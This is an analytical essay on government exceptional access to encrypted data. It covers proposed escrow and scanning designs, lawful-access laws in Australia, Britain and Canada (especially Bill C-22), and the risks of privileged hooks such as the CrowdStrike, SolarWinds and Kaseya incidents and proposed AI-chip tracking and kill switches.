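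Under ARLEAS, a thief with a stolen key would also need an authorisation and would have to leave a public trace in the ledger. This makes it the most direct answer to the claim that a thief and a lawful holder cannot be distinguished mathematically. It still fails if a judge and the police conspire, though the ledger might help the public notice. Detection also doesn't undo the disclosure of messages already read. A foreign agency that wants one minister's messages during a crisis might accept being discovered a week later.

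The design in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) also relies on a public log. Each entry can target only one device and there is no master key, so a sudden attempt at mass surveillance would add thousands of entries to the log. The provider could add fake entries to hide the exact number of interceptions. A supervisory board would have the legal power to stop abuse.

### Scanning before the message is encrypted

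Client-side scanning searches the phone itself without changing the encryption. It usually depends on perceptual hashing, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses it. An organisation that collects illegal images supplies a list of their fingerprints. The software maker installs the list on everyone's devices, and a program there compares the user's pictures with it. Matches can go to a server for a second check, then to a human reviewer and then to the police.

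Apple announced such a system in August 2021 to find images of child sexual abuse. It would have scanned only photos being uploaded to Apple's cloud storage, and a further check would have required about 30 matches. Within 48 hours of the matching algorithm's publication, researchers had made harmless pictures that matched and altered others so that they no longer did. Apple said its later checks would catch false matches, but it delayed the system and eventually abandoned it.

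Abelson and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Bugs in our Pockets*, which is that anyone who controls the list can make the program search for other material, such as a protest photograph or a banned religious text. The program looks for whatever is on the list and cannot tell whether an entry is an abuse image. Users can't check the entries either, because the original images are illegal to possess and a fingerprint does not reveal what the list's owner is looking for.

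An attacker could fool even the organisation that maintains the list. They could subtly alter a real abuse image until its fingerprint matches that of, for example, a photograph of the Tiananmen Square protests, and then submit the altered image. A reviewer would see an abuse image and add it to the list, and phones would then report people who have the protest photograph.

China's Green Dam program is a real example of a list growing beyond its advertised purpose. From 2009 China required the program on all new PCs. Officials presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Flaws in its code let any website a user visited take over the computer. Green Dam is only one badly written program in an authoritarian state, and Apple's scanner would have had much less control over the device.

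Client-side scanning fails the Carnegie principles on authorisation and specificity, since it searches everyone without a warrant and runs on every device. But its effect on security depends on the protection users already have. Apple could already read most photos in its cloud. Scanning on the phone could have let Apple encrypt them while still looking for abuse images, and Monteiro notes that *Bugs in our Pockets* does not claim this would have been less secure than scanning on Apple's servers. For someone whose photos never leave the phone, or whose messages are already end-to-end encrypted, scanning would only add a risk.

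Designs that protect records companies keep in readable form also make people safer, because they restrict access that already exists. In 2010 the FBI wanted to know which phones had been near three bank robberies, and it received connection records for 149,999 people. Researchers later designed a protocol that would have given it only the numbers of phones that had been near all three. In *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, Wright and Varia adapted their puzzles to protect business records.

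The European Union has argued about compulsory scanning since 2022. According to Monteiro, negotiators had removed wording that would have required client-side scanning, though some critics feared that other provisions could bring it back. In July 2026 the European Parliament moved to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the scanning rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026).

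### Using flaws that already exist

In 2014 Bellovin, Blaze, Sandy Clark and Landau proposed that police with a warrant break into a suspect's device through flaws already in its software. Monteiro summarises their argument as being that such flaws will always exist, and that controlled use of them is safer than deliberately adding new ones for everybody. Police would generally have to report flaws so that makers could fix them, and courts and legislators would supervise the practice. The FBI's dispute with Apple over a San Bernardino terrorist's phone ended in much this way in 2016, when an outside party unlocked the phone.

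Warrant-based hacking requires no new mechanism in anyone's phone. Each target takes some work, so hacking is hard to use against a whole population, and a method stops working when the phone's maker fixes the flaw it exploits.

Levy and Robinson object that police who depend on hacking need a stock of unfixed flaws, while the public wants governments to report the flaws they find. They also fear a murky market in which anyone with money can buy the same tools. There is some evidence for this concern. In 2017 someone took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, and extortionists later said they had source code from its competitor Grayshift. More than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools of this kind. Mayer's *Government Hacking* reviews unsealed court filings and finds that the US government has followed the procedural rules for hacking inconsistently.

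Monteiro suggests that limits on hacking, like limits on phone searches, could offset the risks of exceptional access. If a law required Savage's mechanism in every phone but banned police from buying hacking tools, the market for secret flaws might shrink, phone makers might fix more of them, and users might end up safer overall. Nobody knows whether the gains would outweigh the risks. Still, a comparison is incomplete if it counts the dangers of exceptional access but not those of hacking.

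### The European roadmap and newer proposals

The European Commission has set up an expert group to look for the technical solutions it promised. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* gives the second quarter of 2026 as the target date for the group's "technology roadmap", which the Commission does not appear to have published yet. The Commission has not said it will propose a law requiring companies to break encryption. It also plans to fund better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency. These tools could be closer to warrant-based hacking than to an access mandate.

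Security specialists were sceptical from the start. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, quoted a colleague who called the plan a roadmap for "a square that is also round". In May 2025, 39 organisations and 43 experts asked for a real part in the work, according to EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025). In October, CERT.at complained that the report behind the plan offered no concrete solution, only the hope that one would turn up.

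Academics have continued to design such systems without waiting for the Commission. *SEEK* (2026) proposes letting investigators with legal authority run narrow keyword searches on encrypted messages instead of receiving whole decrypted archives, which would reduce how much they learn about innocent conversations. As with client-side scanning, though, much would depend on who chooses the search terms and who can check them.

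### Which premise each design defeats

The case against exceptional access is strongest when one theft exposes everyone (scale), nobody can see the mechanism in use (secrecy), the access stays available for years (permanence), and a single holder can lose it (single holder). In the table, "Yes" means that the design largely removes the condition. These are judgements about designs on paper, most of which have never been tested at scale.

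| Design | Scale | Secrecy | Permanence | Single holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Yes, a thief needs each phone | Yes, the phone stops working | No | No, the maker's key |
| Savage's waiting period | Yes | Yes, the phone shows a notice | Partly, access is slow | Partly, several people could approve |
| Judge, jury and encryptioner | Yes | Mostly, outsiders must take part | Partly, access is slow | Yes |
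| Silent participant | Partly, staff act on each request | No | Partly, old messages stay safe | No, the provider |
| Costly puzzles | Yes, through price | No | No, old messages get cheaper to read | Yes, nobody holds a key |
| Public records | Partly, mass use becomes visible | Yes | No | Partly, police also need a judge |
| Client-side scanning | No | No | No | No, whoever controls the list |
| Warrant-based hacking | Mostly | No | Yes, once the maker fixes the flaw | Partly, others can find the flaw |

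Warrant-based hacking is the only one of these designs that does not build a new way into every user's device. The others would all put an access mechanism in the phones and apps of people whom police will never investigate, though they differ in how much an intruder could do with it.

The designs for phones come closest to meeting the researchers' objections. In Savage's design, the maker's keys remain the main weakness, though the waiting period would make them easier to protect. For messages, a public log could expose a silent participant, while forward secrecy would continue to protect earlier conversations. Police would have to accept that a target who watches the log might suspect a wiretap, and every user's app would still be able to hide a participant.

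## Laws that require access but forbid systemic vulnerabilities

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing between these designs. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 and Canada's Bill C-22, which the Senate passed in December 2026, give officials a general power to order new capabilities but forbid orders that would create a "systemic" vulnerability. This turns the researchers' objection into a legal test. Applying this test means distinguishing a capability that endangers one suspect from one that endangers everybody, which is hard when every user of an app runs the same code. British law gives officials a similar power but does not include this test.

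### Australia's "whole class of technology"

Australian agencies can ask a company for help, order it to give help it can already give, or issue a technical capability notice, which orders it to build something new. Section 317ZG of the Act (Australian Government, 2025) forbids them to use any of these to make a company build a systemic weakness or systemic vulnerability.

The bill originally defined neither term. CIO reported how officials defended this in Parliament. Hamish Hansford of the Home Affairs department said that a systemic weakness for Apple or Google might not be one for Microsoft, because it depended on how each business was built. The head of Australia's signals intelligence agency offered the simpler test that help with one target must not jeopardise other people's information. The opposition politician Mark Dreyfus asked why, if that was the test, the bill did not contain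 it.

Parliament added definitions before passing the Act. A systemic weakness or systemic vulnerability is one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definitions exclude a flaw selectively introduced into "target technologies" connected with a particular person, even if that person has not yet been identified. A target technology can be a single phone, or an online service so far as the person uses it. Even a selective flaw is forbidden if it is likely to jeopardise someone else's information by creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access it, a limit close to the intelligence chief's test.

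The definition leaves the size of a "class" open. If the class is all smartphones, a flaw in every iPhone affects only part of it, so it might not count as systemic. The rule that protects other people's information might not help, because it applies to flaws introduced selectively, and a flaw in every iPhone is not selective. A court would probably choose a narrower class to avoid this result, but the definition does not require it to.

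Reviewers have criticized the Act from the start. In December 2018 Parliament's human rights committee found the scheme "unlikely to constitute a proportionate limitation" on privacy and free expression, according to *(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Robertson and Israel, 2026). In 2020 James Renwick, then the official monitor of Australia's national security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices and that Parliament drop the term "systemic vulnerability" because it duplicated "systemic weakness".

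Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares the Australian, British and Canadian laws in *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?* (2026). He reports that Australia's privacy regulator repeatedly asked for clearer wording and singled out "whole class of technology", "target technologies" and "connected" as ambiguous. Apple warned that officials might order smart speaker makers to install eavesdropping functions, or order a tool to unlock one person's device even if it could unlock everyone else's. By late 2024, however, nobody had publicly reported a technical capability notice, so the definitions had gone almost untested in public for six years. Agencies may have got what they wanted through voluntary requests or used notices in secret.

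### Apple and the British notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with interception, hacking warrants and requests for communications data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it. The home secretary must consider whether the notice is proportionate, but Geist points out that the Act has no exception for systemic vulnerabilities.

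Britain's order that Apple provide access to encrypted cloud data worldwide was a notice of this kind. The Home Office issued it in January 2025, and the press found out the next month. Apple responded by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection, a feature that encrypts cloud backups end-to-end, from Britain.

As a result, Apple holds the keys to British users' backups. Police can get the contents with a warrant, and so could an intruder who obtained the keys. These users became less secure even though Apple built no back door and nobody broke in. *Keys Under Doormats* is mainly about the danger of an access mechanism once it exists. A mandate can also reduce security if a company removes a protection rather than weaken it, as Apple did here.

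In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected the government's request to keep the bare facts of Apple's challenge secret. The government later gave up its worldwide demand but reportedly issued the narrower second notice. In June 2026 Khoo and colleagues wrote that the British regime was still under legal challenge and the feature still unavailable to devices connecting from Britain.

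With a workable definition, a ban on systemic vulnerabilities would have given Apple good grounds to object to the first notice, because a way into every iCloud account in the world endangers far more people than any investigation could involve. It should also have given Apple grounds to object to the second, because a way into every British account still affects millions of people whom police have no reason to investigate.

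### What Canada's bill lets officials order

Only mobile carriers in Canada must now be able to intercept communications, according to the lawyers Song and Graham (2026) in *Bill C-22*. Police make ad hoc arrangements with other telephone and internet companies. One supporter of the bill, quoted by openparliament.ca, said that some providers cannot carry out court orders because they never built the infrastructure, and that investigations had gone cold for this reason alone.

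The same speaker called Canada the only country among its close intelligence allies in the G7 without a lawful access regime. This is misleading, because Canada already has a narrow regime in its rules for mobile carriers. Khoo and colleagues add that the United States and New Zealand impose wiretapping duties only on telephone and internet access companies. Among these allies, only Britain and Australia have powers as broad as those in the bill.

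Part 2 of Bill C-22 would create the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act. Under the text introduced in March 2026, which the privacy group PACC (2026) reproduces, cabinet could decide which kinds of company are "core providers" and, by regulation, require them to build and maintain access capabilities and install equipment. The public safety minister could impose the same duties on any other electronic service provider by order, with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official.

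The term covers almost any digital service. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), of the University of Calgary, write in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* that it could cover small developers and the open-source projects on which much of the internet's security depends. A flaw in a widely used open-source component would spread to every product that contains it.

Before making an order, the minister must consider its benefits to investigations, its cost and feasibility, and its effects on customers, privacy and cybersecurity. The provider can make representations before the order is made but must keep the order secret. A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to C$250,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of refusal could cost about C$91 million, which Apple could afford but most app makers could not.

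### A definition in three versions

The bill's main protection lets a provider refuse to comply with a requirement that would make it introduce a systemic vulnerability or stop it from fixing one. The March text defined a systemic vulnerability as a flaw in a service's "electronic protections" that creates "a substantial risk that secure information could be accessed" by someone with no right or authority to it. Electronic protections are authentication, encryption and any other type of data protection that cabinet adds by regulation.

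In April, Geist pointed out that Bill C-22 contradicted itself. One section exempted providers from complying with orders that would create a systemic vulnerability, but another required them to comply with any order. On 26 May, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told the House committee studying the bill that it improved on an earlier version but needed more amendments to protect privacy (Jerome, 2026, *Bill C-22 requires further amendments to ‘ensure privacy protections,’ commissioner says*).

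The House of Commons public safety committee's *SECU Committee Report* (2026) lists the changes that followed in June:

- The risk no longer has to be "substantial". It has to be "credible" and "based on recognized international technical standards".
- The definition now excludes a risk that relates only to information about people to whom a warrant, order or other legal authority to access information applies.
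- Nobody can use the Act to make a provider decrypt its customers' information, or ensure that officials can decrypt it, unless the provider supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it.
- A provider may refuse if an order "would have the effect of requiring" a systemic vulnerability. The earlier text covered only an order that would require one.
- The duty to obey an order now gives way to the right to refuse, which also covers the compliance orders that inspectors issue.

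The word "credible" is better for providers than "substantial". Suppose a thief had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking over an access function. Officials could reasonably deny that the risk was substantial, but they would find it harder to deny that it was credible, especially after the break-ins at American carriers. The reference to technical standards works against providers, because they might find no international standard that deals with secret access functions.

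The House of Commons passed the amended bill on 18 June, after the government cut debate short, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026).

In November the Senate's national security committee revised the definition again, by 8 votes to 5 and against the wishes of the bill's sponsor. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that the committee dropped the reference to technical standards and added the risk that someone could alter data. The addition covers dangers such as the forged messages that escrowed session keys make possible. The committee kept the exclusion for people under a warrant.

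### "No backdoors" and a "minor opening"

The Canadian government argues that Part 2 of Bill C-22 gives police the practical means to use powers they already have. In a briefing, the Government of Canada (2026) says this part creates no new authorities for police or the intelligence service. Public Safety Canada's notes from May, as summarised in *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), add that the bill requires no back doors and that providers may decline anything that would create a systemic vulnerability. The journalist Justin Ling, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Bill C–22 Can Be Corrected*, also writes that the bill does not force companies to add back doors.

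The decryption rule supports this case. Officials could not order the maker of an end-to-end encrypted app to decrypt messages, because the maker holds no key. They also could not order it to give police a key, because the maker would then be ensuring that police could decrypt messages. This seems to rule out ordinary escrow for such an app.

But in September Gary Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, described the bill less firmly, saying that cracking encryption was off limits except in "extenuating circumstances", where there was a "minor opening" (Geist, 2026, *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?*). It is not clear what that opening is if officials can never order a company to weaken encryption. Ontario's provincial police commissioner complained that the bill would still leave police hindered, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups said that the bill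 could still require them to weaken encryption or build interception functions. Both complaints could be right, because the bill may deny police the messages they most want and still let officials order other functions that create risks.

In May, one witness told the House of Commons public safety committee (2026) that the bill certainly created new risks, because each added access point is a potential target. The witness said the main question was whether the bill did enough to limit those risks. This is a better question than whether the bill contains a back door, because each side defines that term to suit itself.

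Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies digital surveillance, identified several ways around the limit. In its joint submission with the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Robertson and Khoo (2026) first object that the word "systemic" implies officials may order other kinds of vulnerabilities. They draw a comparison to the FBI's demand that Apple create a way around the iPhone's encryption. The FBI did not call this a vulnerability because it intended to use the method only on phones that police had lawfully seized.

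They also point out that the right to refuse covers only vulnerabilities "related to that service". A library or airport could receive an order to equip its Wi-Fi network to install spyware on phones that connect to it. The weakness would be in the phones, so the network's operator could not refuse on this ground. The example is extreme, and the minister would have to weigh the order's effect on cybersecurity, but the June amendments did not change the phrase.

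Another objection is that the definition may not cover foreign spies. It counts only access by someone without "any right or authority", and a foreign agency may have authority under its own country's law. A Canadian court would probably not accept that as authority to read Canadians' data, but Parliament could remove the doubt by specifying authority under Canadian law.

Robertson and Khoo, writing before the June amendments, objected that cabinet could redefine the key terms by regulation. The amendments partly address this, since cabinet apparently can no longer redefine any term that the Act defines. But the Act does not define "encryption", "authentication" or "secure information", which are used in its definition of "systemic vulnerability", so cabinet could still narrow that definition by defining those terms.

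Lyn and colleagues find a gap in the decryption rule as well. They accept that it may protect end-to-end encryption but think it does little for the encryption people use to visit websites. When Alice uses her bank's website, the bank has the keys to the connection because it has to read what she sends. Such a company supplied the encryption and can undo it, so the rule does not protect the company. Police can already get some of this information from such companies with a court order. The added risk comes from any new equipment that makes the information available on demand, and to avoid installing it the company would have to rely on the right to refuse.

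### One suspect's code on every phone

Suppose police have a warrant for Alice's messages in an end-to-end encrypted app. The minister orders the app's maker to add a function that copies messages on her phone before the app encrypts them and sends the copies to police. Because the maker ships the same app to everyone, every user's phone gets the function. It stays off until the maker's server sends an instruction that names an account, and police intend to use it only on Alice. Does the ban on systemic vulnerabilities excuse the maker from complying with the order?

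The app's maker would probably cite the decryption rule first, since it has no key to its users' messages. But officials could reply that nobody has to decrypt anything, because the function copies Alice's words before the app encrypts them. The maker could more easily use this rule to refuse the silent participant that GCHQ's staff proposed, because police would then decrypt messages with a key that the maker had arranged for them.

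The right to refuse is more promising, but the maker must show, among other things, a credible risk that someone without authority could reach secure information. A thief who took over the maker's server, or stole the key that signs its instructions, could turn the function on for other users. The House's text also requires the maker to base this risk on recognised international standards, but the Senate's text does not.

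The exclusion for people under a warrant should not defeat the maker's case, because it covers a risk that relates *only* to information about those people, and this function puts every user's messages at risk. Geist records in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026) that he told senators the exclusion leaves room to order providers to build access capabilities into their systems. He is right about the government's likely argument that a function aimed at Alice endangers only Alice. But if the maker can show that a thief could aim the function at Bob, the word "only" supports the maker's case.

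The term "electronic protections" is a bigger problem for the maker because it covers authentication and encryption, and the function leaves the cipher untouched. Robertson and Khoo argue that client-side scanning falls outside the definition for much the same reason. The maker could answer that encryption protects nothing if the app discloses the message first, or that a hidden instruction from the server bypasses the phone's authentication of its user. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court might reject them. Cabinet could settle the matter by adding other types of data protection to the definition.

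The June change to "would have the effect of requiring" also helps the maker. If the only practical way to comply is to ship one version to everyone, the order has the effect of requiring the wider risk, even though officials could say that they asked only for access to Alice and that the maker chose to send the code to everyone.

So the maker is probably excused if a court accepts that the function weakens encryption or authentication. The answer changes if the maker can send the function only to Alice's phone, like the disguised upgrade that Abelson and colleagues imagined. Other users would not have the code, so the main risk would be that a thief used it to read Alice's messages. The exclusion covers that risk, so the maker would have to comply. But the maker would also have to learn how to sign covert versions of its app for individual customers, and a thief or another government could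 try to exploit that process. It is again uncertain whether this counts as a weakness in authentication.

The exclusion is also unfair to Alice, who may be innocent. A warrant for police to read her messages does not entitle criminals to read them. The wording also covers people subject to any "order or other authority to access information", which could include witnesses as well as suspects. Alice's messages concern Bob too, so it is unclear whether a risk to their conversation relates "only" to information about her.

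Australia's test would probably lead to a similar result through different reasoning. Code on every phone is not selectively introduced, so the maker could call it a systemic weakness if its users' phones or its app make up a "class of technology". If the code were on Alice's phone alone, the exclusion would apply unless the maker could show a material risk to other people. The Australian limit on the exclusion expressly makes other people's information relevant, whereas in the Canadian text its relevance depends on the word "only".

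In practice, much depends on who decides whether an order would create a systemic vulnerability. The maker can argue its case to the minister before the order is issued, and can later ask the Federal Court to review it after giving the minister fifteen days' notice. If the maker refuses to comply and turns out to be wrong, it risks the daily penalty, though due diligence is a defence. It cannot freely consult outside researchers, because the order is secret. The June amendments let the minister authorise disclosure, limited each order to two years and gave an intelligence review body copies of approved orders. They did not add the mandatory independent technical assessment that Geist had proposed. Such an assessment would be valuable because the hardest question in the test case, what a thief could do with the function, is an engineering one.

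### The safeguard the Senate rejected

On 3 December 2026 Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed a more direct amendment, which would have barred anyone from using Part 2 to make a provider decrypt information or to make it circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. Woo had cited recent AI incidents as a reason for caution in an earlier speech titled *Bill C-22*. The Senate defeated the amendment by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions.

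*I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), Geist's account of the debate, criticises the bill's supporters for giving inconsistent reasons. Senator Tony Dean said the amendment was an attempt to erode the framework, but also that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. Senator Paula Simons asked whether it could be both, and Dean said he believed it could.

Dean's position is less contradictory than it sounds. The amendment covered any electronic protection, including authentication and types of encryption that a company can undo, so it could be redundant for end-to-end messages and still block other orders. But that reading also implies that officials want to keep the option of ordering companies to get around some protections, which makes the assurance about back doors less comforting. In the test case, Woo's wording would have simplified the app maker's argument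 by removing the need to prove a credible risk to other users. The maker would still have had to persuade a court that copying messages before encryption circumvents a protection.

Senator Pierre Dalphond asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Apple and Signal than the United States does, since the bill's decryption rule follows CALEA. As Geist replies, CALEA exempts information services, which include electronic messaging. Neither the March text nor the June amendments included CALEA's rule that officials may not forbid a feature. A provider that holds its customers' keys and wants to switch to end-to-end encryption might therefore be ordered to maintain its access capability. The provider could argue that holding the keys is itself a vulnerability that it has a right to fix, but the bill does not settle this.

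The Senate then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and returned it to the House of Commons, which must now decide whether to accept the Senate's amendments. One amendment, which the government opposed in committee, would require cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. Signal has told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Its departure would deprive its Canadian users of a protection, much as Apple's withdrawal did to users in Britain.

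## Privileged hooks in defensive systems and which premises carry over

The Canadian, Australian and British laws concern functions that a company would add because officials want them. Most organisations have already installed security software whose privileged hooks can control many machines at once. Researchers and members of Congress have also proposed hooks for AI chips that would let an outsider check where a chip is or shut it down.

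### Security software

An ordinary program has limited rights. It can't read another program's memory, and if it crashes, the rest of the computer keeps working. Code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no such limits, but if it crashes, the whole machine stops. Makers of security software often run part of their product in the kernel because malicious software that had taken over the computer could otherwise hide from the product or remove it.

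On Windows, CrowdStrike's Falcon uses a program called the sensor, which watches which programs start and what they connect to, and reports to the American company's servers. The customer's security staff can use a web page to cut a suspicious machine off from the network, or to open a remote command line on it and run scripts. CrowdStrike's own staff can change what every customer's sensors look for by releasing small configuration files. So an intruder with a customer's login could reach that customer's machines, and one who controlled CrowdStrike's release system could reach all customers' machines.

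On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one of these files "as part of regular operations", according to its *Executive Summary* (2024), and Windows machines around the world crashed. The file required the sensor to examine 21 values, but another part of the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, and because the sensor was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated check, and SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were restarting, loading the file and crashing again, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

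The outage affected more than 8 million machines (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). Microsoft estimated 8.5 million at the time, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they do not use that file (CrowdStrike, *Technical Details*). By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

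A bug caused the CrowdStrike outage, not an attack. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that an attacker could not have used the bug to run code or gain more privileges. This is a vendor's judgement of its own product, though CrowdStrike says the analysis was peer reviewed. The outage is therefore good evidence of how far and how fast a single file can travel through such a hook, but poor evidence of how easily an intruder could take one over.

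### Signed updates

Software makers sign their updates so that customers' machines can reject forgeries. The maker computes a hash of the update, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs it with a private key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(update))

The customer's machine holds the matching public key. It computes the hash again, checks whether the signature matches, and installs the update if it does. This proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless.

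An attacker can therefore steal the key, or slip bad code into the update before the maker signs it. Abelson and colleagues mention that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Duqu 2, a later spying program, both relied on stolen signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that builds Orion from its source code. They left a program there that waited for a build to begin, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and began shipping it in March 2020, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key, and every customer's signature check passed. The hidden code waited up to two weeks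 before contacting the attackers, who then decided which victims to pursue.

In a filing with the US securities regulator on 14 December 2020, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of Orion. The White House said two months later that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If all of these were Orion customers, the attackers exploited roughly 0.6 percent of the networks open to them. They had reason to limit their targets, since each new victim increased the risk of discovery. The security company FireEye eventually found the intrusion while investigating a theft from its own network.

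The SolarWinds case also bears on the phone-unlocking designs of Ozzie and Savage, who compare the phone maker's unlocking key to the keys that sign updates. Even if SolarWinds had guarded its signing key perfectly, it could still have signed the attackers' code. A phone maker with a perfectly guarded unlocking key could likewise unlock phones for someone who had tampered with the system that passes on police requests.

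### Remote management tools

Many small businesses pay a service provider to manage their computers. The provider runs a central server, and each client's machine runs a program called an agent, usually with full administrator rights. The agent fetches tasks from the server and runs them. This lets a technician install a program on a thousand machines remotely, but anyone who gets past the server's login can do the same.

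The criminal group REvil did this on 2 July 2021 with VSA, a remote management tool from the software company Kaseya. The group used flaws in VSA to get past the login on servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. It then had the agents install a supposed fix, which switched off Microsoft's antivirus and encrypted the machines' files. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock everyone's files.

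In its incident updates that month, Kaseya reported that the attack had affected fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that those customers served. At those upper limits, each server the criminals broke into gave them access to about 25 businesses on average. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop was not a Kaseya customer, but it had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because the attack had disabled its tills.

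The criminals had to attack each server separately, since they had not taken over a master control at Kaseya. That should have limited the damage, but all the servers had the same flaws, and dozens of separate companies lost control of their hooks within hours. The formula for the risk from many key holders assumes that they fail independently, which these companies did not.

### Location checks and remote disabling for AI chips

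The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. One proposed answer is to have each chip prove roughly where it is. A landmark server, a computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after a time t can be at most

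d = c × t / 2

from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look nearer. However, someone who extracted the chip's private key could put it in an ordinary computer beside the landmark server and answer from there while the chip ran somewhere else.

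Other proposals would also let an outsider stop the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Such a control is unusual because the regulator could stop a machine by doing nothing. If the licensing office lost its key, or an attacker cut the office off from the internet for long enough, lawful data centres would stop too.

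Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected to back doors and kill switches in chips on 5 August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators summoned it to explain supposed back doors in a chip it sold in China. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have neither and should not. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning and argued that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected remote wiping on smartphones as a model, which some people had suggested, because that feature is optional and under the user's control.

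Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing a shut-off, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can switch off. But Reber's argument is essentially the one in "Keys Under Doormats", and it is strong against a shut-off that every chip must contain. It is weaker against location checks, because an attacker who took over a landmark server would learn where chips are but could not shut them down.

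Nvidia may be able to track its chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

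### What the Chip Security Act would require

Those rules are in the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025 with Foster among the cosponsors. The original text, reproduced in ETO's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" very broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman says the country needs confidence that exported chips do not reach China's military.

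Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add a longer version of the Chip Security Act to the House's annual defence bill. It would give the commerce secretary a year to require that exported AI chips come with a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. This could be an inspection of the data centre, a statement from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for, or a timed check through a landmark server. The first two need no hook. The extra work for the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

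The June text states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It also does not direct changes to hardware or apply to chips in the United States. These assurances are limited, because a law that does not direct an official to do something may still permit it. Within two years the secretary would have to study stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use", and could then make some of them compulsory. A mechanism that prevents unauthorised use sounds much like a kill switch. The study would have to consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities, but chip makers would have no right under the text to refuse on that ground, unlike service providers under Canada's bill.

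The secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The record couldn't be used to control the chips, but the theft of Google's surveillance records suggests that foreign intelligence agencies would want to read it.

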